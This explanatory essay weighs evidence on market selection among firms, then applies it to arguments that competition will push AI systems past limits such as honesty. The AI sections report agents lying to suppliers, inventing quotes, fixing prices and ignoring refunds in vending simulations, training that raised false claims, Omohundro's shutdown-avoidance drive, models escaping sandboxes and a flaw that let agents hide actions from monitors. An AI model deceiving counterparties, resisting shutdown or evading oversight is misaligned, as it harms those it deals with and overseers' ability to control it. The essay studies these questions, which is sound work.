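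Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions*, compared firms' bids in the market's early years with the profit-maximizing benchmark. The firms with the most at stake bid close to it. Smaller firms submitted schedules that were much too steep, meaning they demanded far higher prices than they should have before selling more.

Suppose a small firm has a 20-megawatt plant that costs 30 per megawatt-hour to run. The market price is 40, but the firm offers the power only at 90, so the plant stays off and the firm forgoes a profit of 200 an hour. A large firm making the same mistake with 1,000 megawatts would forgo 10,000 an hour. If a team of skilled traders costs 500 an hour, only the large firm would gain by hiring one. This fits Hortaçsu and Puller's conclusion that the size of the stakes affects how well firms bid.

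Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, estimated how many steps ahead each Texas electricity firm reasons about its rivals' bids. Larger firms reasoned further, as did firms whose managers had more education. Small firms keep cheap plants off the market, so more expensive plants run in their place. Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated that a merger that improves the bidding for a small firm's plants can therefore make the market more efficient, even though it leaves fewer competitors.

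The large firms' success supports the maximizer claim but not the equilibrium claim, because a large seller that bids optimally holds back some power to keep the price up, just as the table workshop stops at seven tables. Selection may never correct the small firms' bidding mistakes, because these extra sales are a small part of their business. Like the workshop with the cheap supplier, a small firm can bid badly for years and still make money.

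High stakes don't guarantee that a firm will behave as a single maximizer, either. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, used internal data and pricing models from a large American airline that devotes a great deal of money and expertise to pricing. They found that a model of one rational decision maker doesn't describe the airline's prices well. A model in which separate departments each supply an input to a pricing rule describes them much better. In their simulations, prices set by a unified maximizer would leave society worse off than the airline's existing prices.

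### Indian plants that didn't adopt profitable practices

The best evidence on whether firms neglect opportunities comes from an experiment in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013), which studied 17 large textile firms near Mumbai with 28 plants between them. Consultants gave a randomly chosen group of plants several months of free help with 38 basic practices, such as recording why machines break down, tracking defects and keeping an inventory of yarn. The other plants received only a short diagnosis.

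Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that received help, because they wasted less cloth, held less stock and ran their looms more efficiently. Bloom and colleagues estimate that profit rose by roughly $300,000 a year per plant. Within three years, the firms that received help had also opened more plants. The sample is small, but the random choice of plants makes it hard to attribute the difference to anything else.

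Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms hadn't adopted the practices earlier mostly because their owners lacked information. Some owners had never heard of them, and others didn't believe they would be profitable.

Competition hadn't corrected the mistake because well-managed firms couldn't expand easily. Owners trusted only family members to run a plant, so the number of plants a firm had depended largely on how many male relatives were available. High tariffs also protected the industry from foreign cloth. Like farming, textile weaving in Mumbai is an old industry with many firms, but it lacks the easy expansion that Winter's conditions also require. That appears to have been enough to keep badly run plants open.

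In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a key manager had left or the directors had too little time. But they were still well ahead of the other plants. Many practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but few had spread between firms, so the imitation that Alchian expected mostly didn't happen. Owners may not have noticed or understood what their neighbors were doing.

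American iron ore producers also wasted resources for a long time. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity? Lessons from the Dramatic Recovery of the U.S. and Canadian Iron Ore Industries*, reports that mines near the Great Lakes had faced almost no foreign competition in their local market for nearly a century. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered ore in Chicago at much lower prices. Output per worker, which had barely changed for a decade, doubled within a few years, mostly because of changes in work practices. The mines could have made these changes earlier, but like Winter's satisficing firms, they looked for improvements only when threatened with losses.

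### Could hidden costs explain the mistakes?

Economists who defend profit maximization often reply that the firms know something the researcher doesn't. A chain that charged different prices in different towns might anger its customers, and a mill owner who kept detailed records might attract the tax inspector. Given such risks, an apparent mistake may be the most profitable choice.

That reply is too general, because some unmeasured cost could explain any behavior. For the median retail chain, the cost would have to be about $16 million a year, far more than a few pricing analysts would cost. Angry customers could conceivably cost that much, and scanner data from chains that have always charged uniform prices can't rule it out. In Texas, hidden costs convincingly explain the behavior of the smallest firms, whose gains from better bidding wouldn't have paid for a trading team.

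The Indian experiment is the hardest to reconcile with this defense, because the researchers gave the firms only advice. If the practices' hidden costs had exceeded their benefits, the owners would have dropped all of them once the consultants left. They dropped about half, so the hidden costs may have been real for some practices. But they kept the rest for nine years, and those practices must have been worth adopting before anybody offered free help.

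Defenders of profit maximization can count ignorance as a cost and argue that the mills were maximizing given what they knew. This has the same drawback as counting the accountant's fee. An economist who assumed that the mills had already adopted every profitable practice would have wrongly predicted that free advice would have no effect.

### Do small mistakes matter for markets?

Friedman could accept all of these findings and ask whether they change any prediction about markets. Often they don't. An economist who assumed profit maximization would usually predict correctly which of two retail chains charges more and how the largest Texas generators will bid.

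But predictions fail when they concern the choice the firm gets wrong, even if the mistake costs as little as charging a single price for coffee. If a factory closes and a town's incomes fall, a model of profit-maximizing stores predicts that local prices will fall, but a chain with one national price won't cut them. An economist judging a merger between two chains would make a similar error by assuming that the new company will raise prices only in towns where both had stores.

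The mills' mistakes were large. A change that required little new machinery raised productivity by 17%, and no theory that assumes firms maximize profits can explain why the mills went so long without making it.

### Which claims the data support

The survival claim, that surviving firms make non-negative profits, is generally true. Profitable plants last longer than others, and Foster and colleagues found this even for plants whose advantage comes from customer demand rather than production methods. But unprofitable firms can survive when someone else covers their losses, as Japanese banks did.

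The prediction claim also does fairly well for slow changes. Alchian thought economists could foresee changes like the growth of retail chains, which didn't require any owner to optimize. But he put most weight on some firms growing while others shrink, and among the established firms that Dosi and colleagues studied, this accounted for a tenth or less of productivity growth in the typical industry. Most of the growth came from firms changing what they did. An economist who wants to predict an industry's response over five or ten years therefore needs to know how firms learn, which is much closer to Nelson and Winter's theory than to Alchian's example of travelers who choose their roads out of Chicago at random.

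The evidence that firms maximize profits is mixed. Large generators in Texas come close, and retail chains get their overall price levels about right. But small generators fall short, and chains do not set the most profitable price for each store. The Indian mills also fell short, even after years of competing with one another. Firms seem to maximize profits when the stakes are high and they can see the results of their choices, and selection does not appear to explain why some firms maximize and others don't.

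The equilibrium claim has the least support. Plants in the same industry can differ by a factor of almost two in what they earn from the same inputs, which wouldn't happen in a textbook competitive equilibrium where everyone can use the same methods. The claim looks most plausible in industries where buyers can easily switch suppliers, since productivity varies less there. Even there, nobody has shown that market selection, rather than managers' own efforts, made firms' productivity more similar.

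## The claim that competition will push AI systems toward unconstrained goal pursuit

Several writers on artificial intelligence make an argument that resembles Friedman's about firms. They expect competition to favor unconstrained goal pursuit, in which a system pursues its objective without limits such as honesty, legality or deference to people. They reason that limits put systems and developers at a disadvantage, so those that accept limits should lose ground to those that don't.

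Suppose the owner of the table workshop uses an AI agent to buy wood. One agent tells suppliers only the truth and pays 30 for the wood in a table. Another invents rival offers and pays 28. At seven tables a week, switching to the second agent raises the workshop's profit from 190 to 204. Invented offers could then spread in three ways:

- In the developer version of the claim, companies that accept limits lose to companies that don't. The maker of the honest agent loses customers until it closes or drops its rule.
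- In the deployment version, customers make more use of systems without limits. One company may sell both agents, and most workshops buy the second.
- In the system version, systems come to pursue their goals without limits whatever their makers intend. The maker has ruled out invented offers, but the agent ends up inventing them anyway.

All three versions assume that the limit reduces profit. If suppliers found out about the invented offers and stopped selling to the workshop, the honest agent would be more profitable, and competition would spread honesty.

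### Hendrycks on natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection operates wherever competing systems differ, and that a species that looks after only itself usually does better than one that helps others. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's definition of natural selection, which requires variation, differences in survival and reproduction, and inheritance. Hendrycks thought AI would meet all three requirements because there will be many systems, some will do better than others, and people will keep and copy some of their features. Selection among firms has essentially the same requirements.

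These requirements don't determine which features win. Hendrycks fills this gap in a passage that Boudry and Friederich, two philosophers who dispute his argument, quote in *The Selfish Machine?*. He wrote that "Corporations and governments will adopt the most effective possible AI agents" to beat their rivals, and that such agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morality. This is the deployment version. He also expected competition to push companies toward less transparent systems with more autonomy, which is part of the developer version.

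Friedman appealed to selection to avoid assuming that businessmen can work out the best action. Hendrycks's sentence assumes that corporations can, at least when they choose an agent. Winter's conditions don't apply to this step, because no firm has to shrink or close for it to happen. The step depends on whether buyers can tell which agent is most effective and act on that knowledge. Even then, they can choose only among the agents that somebody has built. Alchian made a similar point about firms' actions.

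Hendrycks's conclusion is also about selfishness, which isn't quite the same as unconstrained goal pursuit. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. It counts AIs as selfish if they help people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. A system could do that while following every instruction. Like "spiteful" in Schaffer's description of firms, "selfish" here describes an effect on others and doesn't require a motive.

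### Systems that improve themselves

One argument that AI systems will move toward unconstrained goal pursuit doesn't depend on competition. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Steve Omohundro, whose company was working on self-improving AI, argued that such systems will come to act like the rational agent of economic theory. This agent has a utility function, which ranks outcomes, and beliefs about how likely they are, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

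Omohundro's argument starts from what he called vulnerabilities, which are ways of using up resources for nothing. Circular preferences create one kind. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving around the loop and burning fuel.

Another kind comes from inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a system assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to no rain. It will pay up to 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. Anyone who sells it both tickets at that price collects 1.20 and pays out 1, whatever the weather.

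A system that can examine and change itself has a reason to remove faults that waste resources, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Omohundro relied on a theorem that a system with none of these faults must behave as a rational economic agent. He then derived four tendencies, or "drives," that serve almost any goal: using resources efficiently, avoiding shutdown, acquiring more resources, and finding new ways to reach the goal.

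Omohundro contrasted self-improvement with evolution. He described a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours every day for a month. Evolution would have removed this behavior if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but it creates rationality only in situations that actually occur. Winter's steady firms had the same problem because they had never been through a slump. Omohundro thought a self-improving system would avoid it by considering situations in advance, so Winter's critique doesn't apply to his argument.

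A related problem does apply, because considering situations in advance uses resources, as hiring an accountant did for the workshop. If finding a vulnerability would use more resources than the system would lose by keeping it, an efficient system leaves it alone. The abstract of *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) makes the more modest claim that systems will try to "approximate" rational economic behavior.

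The larger gap is that a rational agent can still have limits. Suppose the wood-buying agent's utility function adds 1 point for every unit of money it saves and subtracts 1,000 for every false statement it makes. This agent can satisfy the theorem and will never invent an offer to save 2 units of money. The theorem requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but doesn't determine what they are.

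Omohundro said that a system whose top-level goals contradict a drive doesn't have to follow it, though ignoring it has an economic cost, and he called the choice of utility function the critical issue. In the opening example of his 2008 paper, he claimed that "without special precautions" a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself. So he thought these behaviors appear even if nobody programs them in, unless somebody takes care to prevent them.

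He was less optimistic about particular precautions. In a later talk, which Self-Aware Systems posted as *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he considered giving a system a revulsion to changing its own code. He thought the system would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another program to make the changes. This is a difficulty for limits that forbid one narrow action. It is less clear that a system would look for ways around a limit that covers the outcome its makers care about.

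Omohundro also compared such systems to American corporations, because corporations have a mandate to maximize profit. The analogy assumes that firms with this mandate actually maximize profit, which economists have debated since the 1930s.

### Systems that copy themselves

Selection could also produce the system version if AI systems copied themselves without permission. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, made an early argument of this type about future intelligent life in general. He explored scenarios in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organization but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits help a form of life multiply.

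Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* raises a similar worry. Millidge explains in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that Alexander expects AIs to multiply until competition becomes Malthusian, with each earning only just enough to keep going. Competition would remove human values because they don't help an AI multiply.

Suppose a self-copying agent earns 100 a day and pays 60 for the computers it runs on. It can refuse to deceive customers and survive as long as this loses it no more than 40 a day. If copies multiply until the most an agent can earn is 60, one that gives up even 1 can't pay for its computers. Friedman's claim about firms holds under the same condition, that the most a firm can earn only just covers its costs. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on whether competition pushes earnings down that far.

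In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. They think AI that can evolve in this sense may emerge soon. They also argue that imperfect attempts to remove such systems would select for the ability to escape removal, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

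Suppose 1% of the copies of a program can hide from a scan, which deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only 10% of the ones that can hide. After one scan, nearly half of the remaining copies can hide. Selection can work much faster on software than on firms. A firm that grows ten percentage points a year faster than its rivals takes 92 years to go from 1% of a market to 99%, while a program with the same advantage per day would take 92 days.

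Selection among AI systems that copy themselves favors whatever makes more copies, which may not be the goal a system started with. A self-copying chess program that spent its computing time on chess would be outnumbered by one that spent it on copying. Dutta and Radner found a similar difference between firms that maximize profit and firms that survive.

### Competition between values

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Joe Carlsmith assumes that people have solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what their makers want, and asks whether good values could still lose to "locust-like" value systems that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. This is the developer version of the claim on a larger scale, because the competitors are the parties whose values the AI systems serve.

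Like Blume and Easley's patient owners, the locusts would win by spending less. Suppose two groups earn a 5% return on everything they own. One reinvests the whole return, while the other spends a fifth of it on music and so grows at 4%. If the first group starts with 1% of all resources, it owns half after about 460 years.

Carlsmith discusses one possible answer, the "strategy-stealing assumption" that agents with good values can keep their share of resources by copying whatever their rivals do. The music lovers could put off their concerts and grow just as fast as the locusts. But if the locusts never stop growing, the music lovers can't stop either, unless they can at some point protect what they own without growing. One reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, and thought serious countermeasures would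 be necessary if defenders don't have enough of an advantage in space combat.

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that incremental progress in AI, driven by current trends and incentives, could erode human influence over society's key systems without openly hostile AI or a single transformative advance. Their conclusion can hold even if every AI system respects its limits, since an honest and law-abiding accounting program still replaces an accountant. So it shouldn't count as a prediction of unconstrained goal pursuit, though the same incentives may drive both. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which competition alone doesn't guarantee.

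### How closely each version follows the selection argument

| Version | What competes | Who argues for it | Closest claim about firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Companies, or groups with different values | Hendrycks in part, Carlsmith as a worry | Prediction claim, or maximizer claim if only those without limits remain |
| Deployment | AI systems that people choose between | Hendrycks | Maximizer claim |
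| System, through self-improvement | Nothing has to compete | Omohundro | None |
| System, through uncontrolled copying | Self-copying systems | Bostrom, Alexander, Müller and colleagues | Maximizer claim, with copies in place of profit |

The developer version applies the selection argument to AI companies. Its mild form compares two existing kinds of company and predicts that the careless kind will grow relative to the other. Alchian reasoned the same way about hand and mechanized workshops. The much stronger conclusion that only companies without limits will survive requires all of Winter's conditions.

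A company might also drop the limits on its AI systems because it expects to lose customers otherwise. In that case, market selection hasn't eliminated any company. The outcome depends on the company's forecast, which could be wrong, and on whether it and its rivals can agree to keep their limits.

The scenarios of Bostrom, Alexander and Carlsmith describe what the whole world would eventually look like, so they include a counterpart to the equilibrium claim. Blume and Easley's example of table and chair firms shows why that claim needs a separate argument. Even if every surviving system pursued its goal without limits, the systems' effects on one another could keep the world from settling into any particular state.

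These versions also call for different remedies. If a system's own reasoning leads it past its limits, a single careful developer can help by designing its goals well. But if competition removes careful developers, one developer's restraint won't be enough, which is why Bostrom proposed global coordination.

### Breeding and blind selection

Hendrycks ignored the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it makes little theoretical difference in biology. Boudry and Friederich accept that both fit Lewontin's definition, but argue that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people decided which dogs could breed, and often excluded those that attacked people. By the same reasoning, developers and customers who want obedient AI will select for it. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist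 Pedro Domingos, who predicted in 2015 that systems which don't do what we want would "soon die out." Domingos and Hendrycks both reason from selection but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what the selectors reward.

Boudry and Friederich also point out that companies borrow ideas from one another and redesign products from scratch, so AI systems don't inherit their features through separate lines of descent the way animals mostly do.

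Boudry and Friederich then consider whether market competition could defeat the breeders' intentions. Aviation became safer in a competitive market because passengers want to survive their flights and governments regulate airlines. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed failures in Pan Am's security, and costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode standards. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition need not favor dangerous designs if customers, regulators and courts penalize them.

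That "if" matters because buyers don't always bear the harm. Passengers choose an airline partly to protect themselves, but the workshop's owner gains from the agent that invents offers while the suppliers bear the cost, so the owner has less reason to avoid it. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI to be lethal. Their argument is a good reply to Hendrycks's prediction that AI will become selfish by default, but it doesn't rule out the deployment version, because buyers who profit from systems without limits may select for them.

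In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes several objections from Müller and colleagues, who point out that when anyone can download and modify a model, many people select its traits and no single breeder is in charge. Developers may select for docility, while platforms later select for engagement and attackers for offensive ability. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, as it was among medieval farmers, who had no central program either. He adds that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will develop the same traits. He accepts that some of the results may be harmful, as cigarettes are, but attributes the harm to people's intentions.

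This reply is effective against the prediction that all AI will become power-seeking. But someone worried about an agent that deceives suppliers may not care whether evolution or its customers made it deceptive.

Müller and colleagues also object that breeders usually select animals for traits that don't affect control, such as milk or fur, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which does. Boudry answers that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. This is fair evidence that ability alone doesn't create a wish to escape, but weak evidence about Omohundro's chess robot, which could understand and change itself.

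Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, respond that even careful breeding can fail, because developers of complex systems can only test how they behave and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also argue that there is a trade-off between making a system useful and keeping it controllable, a premise that the developer and deployment versions of the claim also need. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have nearly always judged animals by what they could observe, without understanding genetics, though he had already conceded with Friederich that this carries risks.

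Both sides agree that self-copying systems would be dangerous if they got loose. Boudry supports a ban on releasing them, though he thinks attackers and defenders would probably end up in a long arms race, as they have with computer viruses. Müller and colleagues want stricter control. A press release about their work from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research calls for central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete."

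A system could also pretend to be docile while people are selecting it. Boudry and Friederich object that this explanation is circular, because a system that hides selfish aims must already have them. Omohundro's argument could explain those aims without selection, but Boudry and Friederich leave it outside the scope of their paper.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry denies that any existing AI system has the kind of goals this claim requires. He argues that programmed goals are narrow and depend on context, unlike animals' lasting drives, which are tied to self-preservation. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who notes that AI development selects parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems don't face survival pressure. If Drexler is right, training could still produce systems that override limits, but only because of what developers reward, since the systems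 gain nothing by surviving.

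## How well the conditions hold for AI developers and AI systems

Winter's five conditions (variety, persistence, growth, a stable ranking of rules and a stable environment) apply both to the companies that develop AI systems and to the systems that customers use. The evidence below comes from research on other questions, such as how capable or honest a model is, so the judgments about whether each condition holds are inferences from that research.

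### Variety: who offers a system with fewer limits?

AI systems already differ in which tactics they will use. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) describes a test in which one AI model manages another that refuses to do a task. The results differed clearly by developer. Models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, neither escalated to threats nor falsely reported success. The group has since tested newer models, so these differences may have changed.

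Buyers can also loosen the limits on an open-weight model themselves, because anyone can download its parameters and retrain it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A customer who wants fewer limits than the leading companies allow therefore gives up about four months of progress, which is often a small sacrifice.

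Systems with no limits on what they will do are harder to find. In a business simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier and fixed prices. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. So systems vary enough to predict, as Alchian might have, that those with fewer limits could take market share from those with more. The claim that only unconstrained systems will survive also requires someone to offer an unconstrained system that is as capable as its rivals.

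### Persistence: exact copies with short lives

Copying preserves a model's behavior better than it preserves a workshop's rules, because every copy of the model has the same parameters. If one copy of the wood-buying agent invents rival offers, the other copies will tend to do so in the same situation.

But developers replace their models within months, and a new model may not behave like the old one. Andon Labs found deceptive and power-seeking behavior in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported none in Opus 4.8 apart from price-fixing. Twelve days later, Andon Labs reported that Fable 5 had partly returned to the earlier behavior. Selection can do little to spread or eliminate a trait that disappears and returns within a year.

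Customers often change models for reasons unrelated to limits. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of spending on Anthropic's models and Opus 4.7 for 1.7%, according to July 2026 billing figures from Ramp, a company whose cards many businesses use, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). A business that upgraded from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 got an agent that deceived less and, in Andon Labs' tests, earned less. It probably upgraded because the new model was better at something else, such as writing code. As with the workshop that had a cheap supplier but made too many tables, customers choose the whole package, including its limits.

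### Growth, investors and a seven-week lead

Better models bring in money quickly. Willison quotes a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35% in part of one quarter to more than $40 billion, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. A company that outgrew its rivals by 35% every quarter would go from 1% of the market to half in under four years, compared with 46 years if it grew ten percentage points a year faster than they did.

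The condition on growth therefore seems to hold much better for AI developers than for most firms. But developers spend investors' money on computers long before customers pay to use them, so their growth depends partly on what investors expect, as in Blume and Easley's economy with outside investors. Investors who wrongly believe that limits are expensive could leave a careful developer short of money, and investors who believe the opposite could fund it through years of poor sales.

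The stable-environment condition holds much less well. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score for each model, for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, as of June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The longest stay since GPT-4's was just over three months.

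Suppose a developer has 20% of the market and outgrows its rivals by 35% a quarter, but only for seven weeks. Its share rises to about 23%, and then another company takes the lead. If customers buy whichever model is ahead, careful and careless developers will gain and lose customers in turn.

The index measures capability rather than limits, so these figures don't show how quickly the disadvantage of having limits changes. A small, steady disadvantage could still matter in the long run, just as a two-point difference in growth eventually outweighs random variation among ordinary firms. But that takes decades, and the same companies must keep the same limits throughout.

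### Training a model to please an audience

The remaining condition is that the best rule stays the best. For AI, this depends on whether limits on systems reduce sales, and whether they would keep doing so as systems without limits spread. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience, then checked whether the models had become less honest. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

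The experiment had four steps:

1. The model wrote two messages from the same product description, biography or article. There were 1,024 of these for each job.
2. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers compared the messages and chose one. A larger language model played all of them, with a different personality for each.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, it also learned to predict what the audience thought about the messages.
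4. The trained model competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new texts, and another language model checked the messages for harmful content, including false claims.

The table gives the results for the second version.

| Job | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
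| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

After training, false claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model, for example, wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

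The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look sharper than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training, and the 14% is a rise from 2.3 to 2.6 deceptive pitches per hundred.

More importantly, the experiment doesn't show that false claims won the sales. The checker found a false claim in only 2.6% of the trained Llama's sales pitches. Even if all of those pitches had won their contests, the other 97.4% must have won almost 55% of theirs. At least four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from pitches with no detected false claim, and a company could have discarded the rest and kept most of the improvement. This estimate is too high if the checker missed many subtler exaggerations. Still, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so becoming more popular doesn't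 always require being less honest.

The simulated customers also never received the watch case. They couldn't return it, complain or warn anyone else, so the experiment left out most of the ways a false claim can cost a seller money. It does show that a developer who rewards approval can get dishonesty without asking for it. That is closer to careless breeding, in Boudry and Friederich's sense, than to market selection, because no company shrank or closed.

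### Agents told to make money

In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small store in its San Francisco office for about a month, together with Andon Labs. Claude's instructions were to generate profits, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

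Vending-Bench compares models in a simulation where an agent runs a vending machine business for a year. The agent starts with $500, bargains with suppliers, sets prices and handles complaints. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena version, where several agents run machines at the same location and each aims to make more money than the others.

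If misconduct were what paid, the agents that behaved worst should have finished first. In three rounds of Arena tests in 2026 they didn't.

| Test | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, and testers found no deception | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| June | Fable 5 was the only agent to start price-fixing, Opus 4.8 joined in, and GPT-5.5 always refused | Fable 5 finished behind both |
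| July | Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one | About $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3 |

The May result is weaker evidence than it appears that limits on behavior reduce profits. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but Andon Labs traced most of the difference to incompetence. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept charging more than its competitors after sales had stopped. Its weak bargaining is harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, but earlier Claude models had invented competing quotes, so honesty may explain some of that gap.

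In the July test, observing limits on profit-seeking cost little. *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds over six runs and still won, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. Sol's refunds come to about $109 a run, or roughly 1.5% of its final balance. However, Opus 5 holds the record for the highest average balance, $11,182, and it invented supplier quotes. TechRepublic attributes that balance to the competitive test, but TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives it as the score for running a machine without rivals.

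Five or six runs are too few to rank the agents reliably. The simulation also made misconduct unusually safe. Agents could report problems to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and no follow-up. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. The agents also often recognized that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 used this to justify not paying a customer.

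Penalties seemed to matter to the models. When Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing scheme, it usually said that it might get into trouble, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics. So an agent might behave much better in a town where cheated suppliers stop selling to it, and much worse wherever nobody checks. Whether honest or dishonest agents do better would then depend on courts, regulators and whether the people they deal with remember being cheated. Boudry and Friederich made the same argument about airlines. The ranking could also change as dishonest agents spread. If every workshop's agent invents rival offers, suppliers will stop believing any of them, and the trick will no longer save 2 on each table.

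Buyers may also be unable to tell which systems have limits. TechFeed notes that five days before Andon Labs published the Arena results, Anthropic's own evaluation found that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among the company's recent models. Both results could be accurate, because Anthropic used standard audits and the Arena was a contest with no penalties. Like the steady and flexible firms before the slump, two AI systems can get the same audit results and behave differently only when they have a reason to cheat.

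### What developers did under competition in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If leads usually last about seven weeks, few developers will be far enough ahead to pause for long under this rule, though much depends on what counts as significant.

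This is the best evidence for the claim as applied to AI developers, but Anthropic changed its rule because it expected to fall behind, not because market selection had eliminated any developer.

Other decisions that year went the opposite way. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test a model. Axios put the pause at two weeks. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

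In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments during the pause. The agents found software flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet, and the company repaired the flaws before resuming training on October 1. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters 2026) says that OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope.

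So developers can slow down in a highly competitive market. But the pauses of 11 days and two weeks were much shorter than the typical lead on Epoch's index, so they show only that developers can withstand short delays. The developers also acted only after something had gone wrong, as Winter's satisficing firms do. Shelving a model costs more than pausing, but an agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, so a company that cared only about profit might have shelved it too.

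Outsiders have trouble judging how good a developer's safeguards are. On October 22, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. Customers know even less, so they can hardly reward the developer with the best safeguards.

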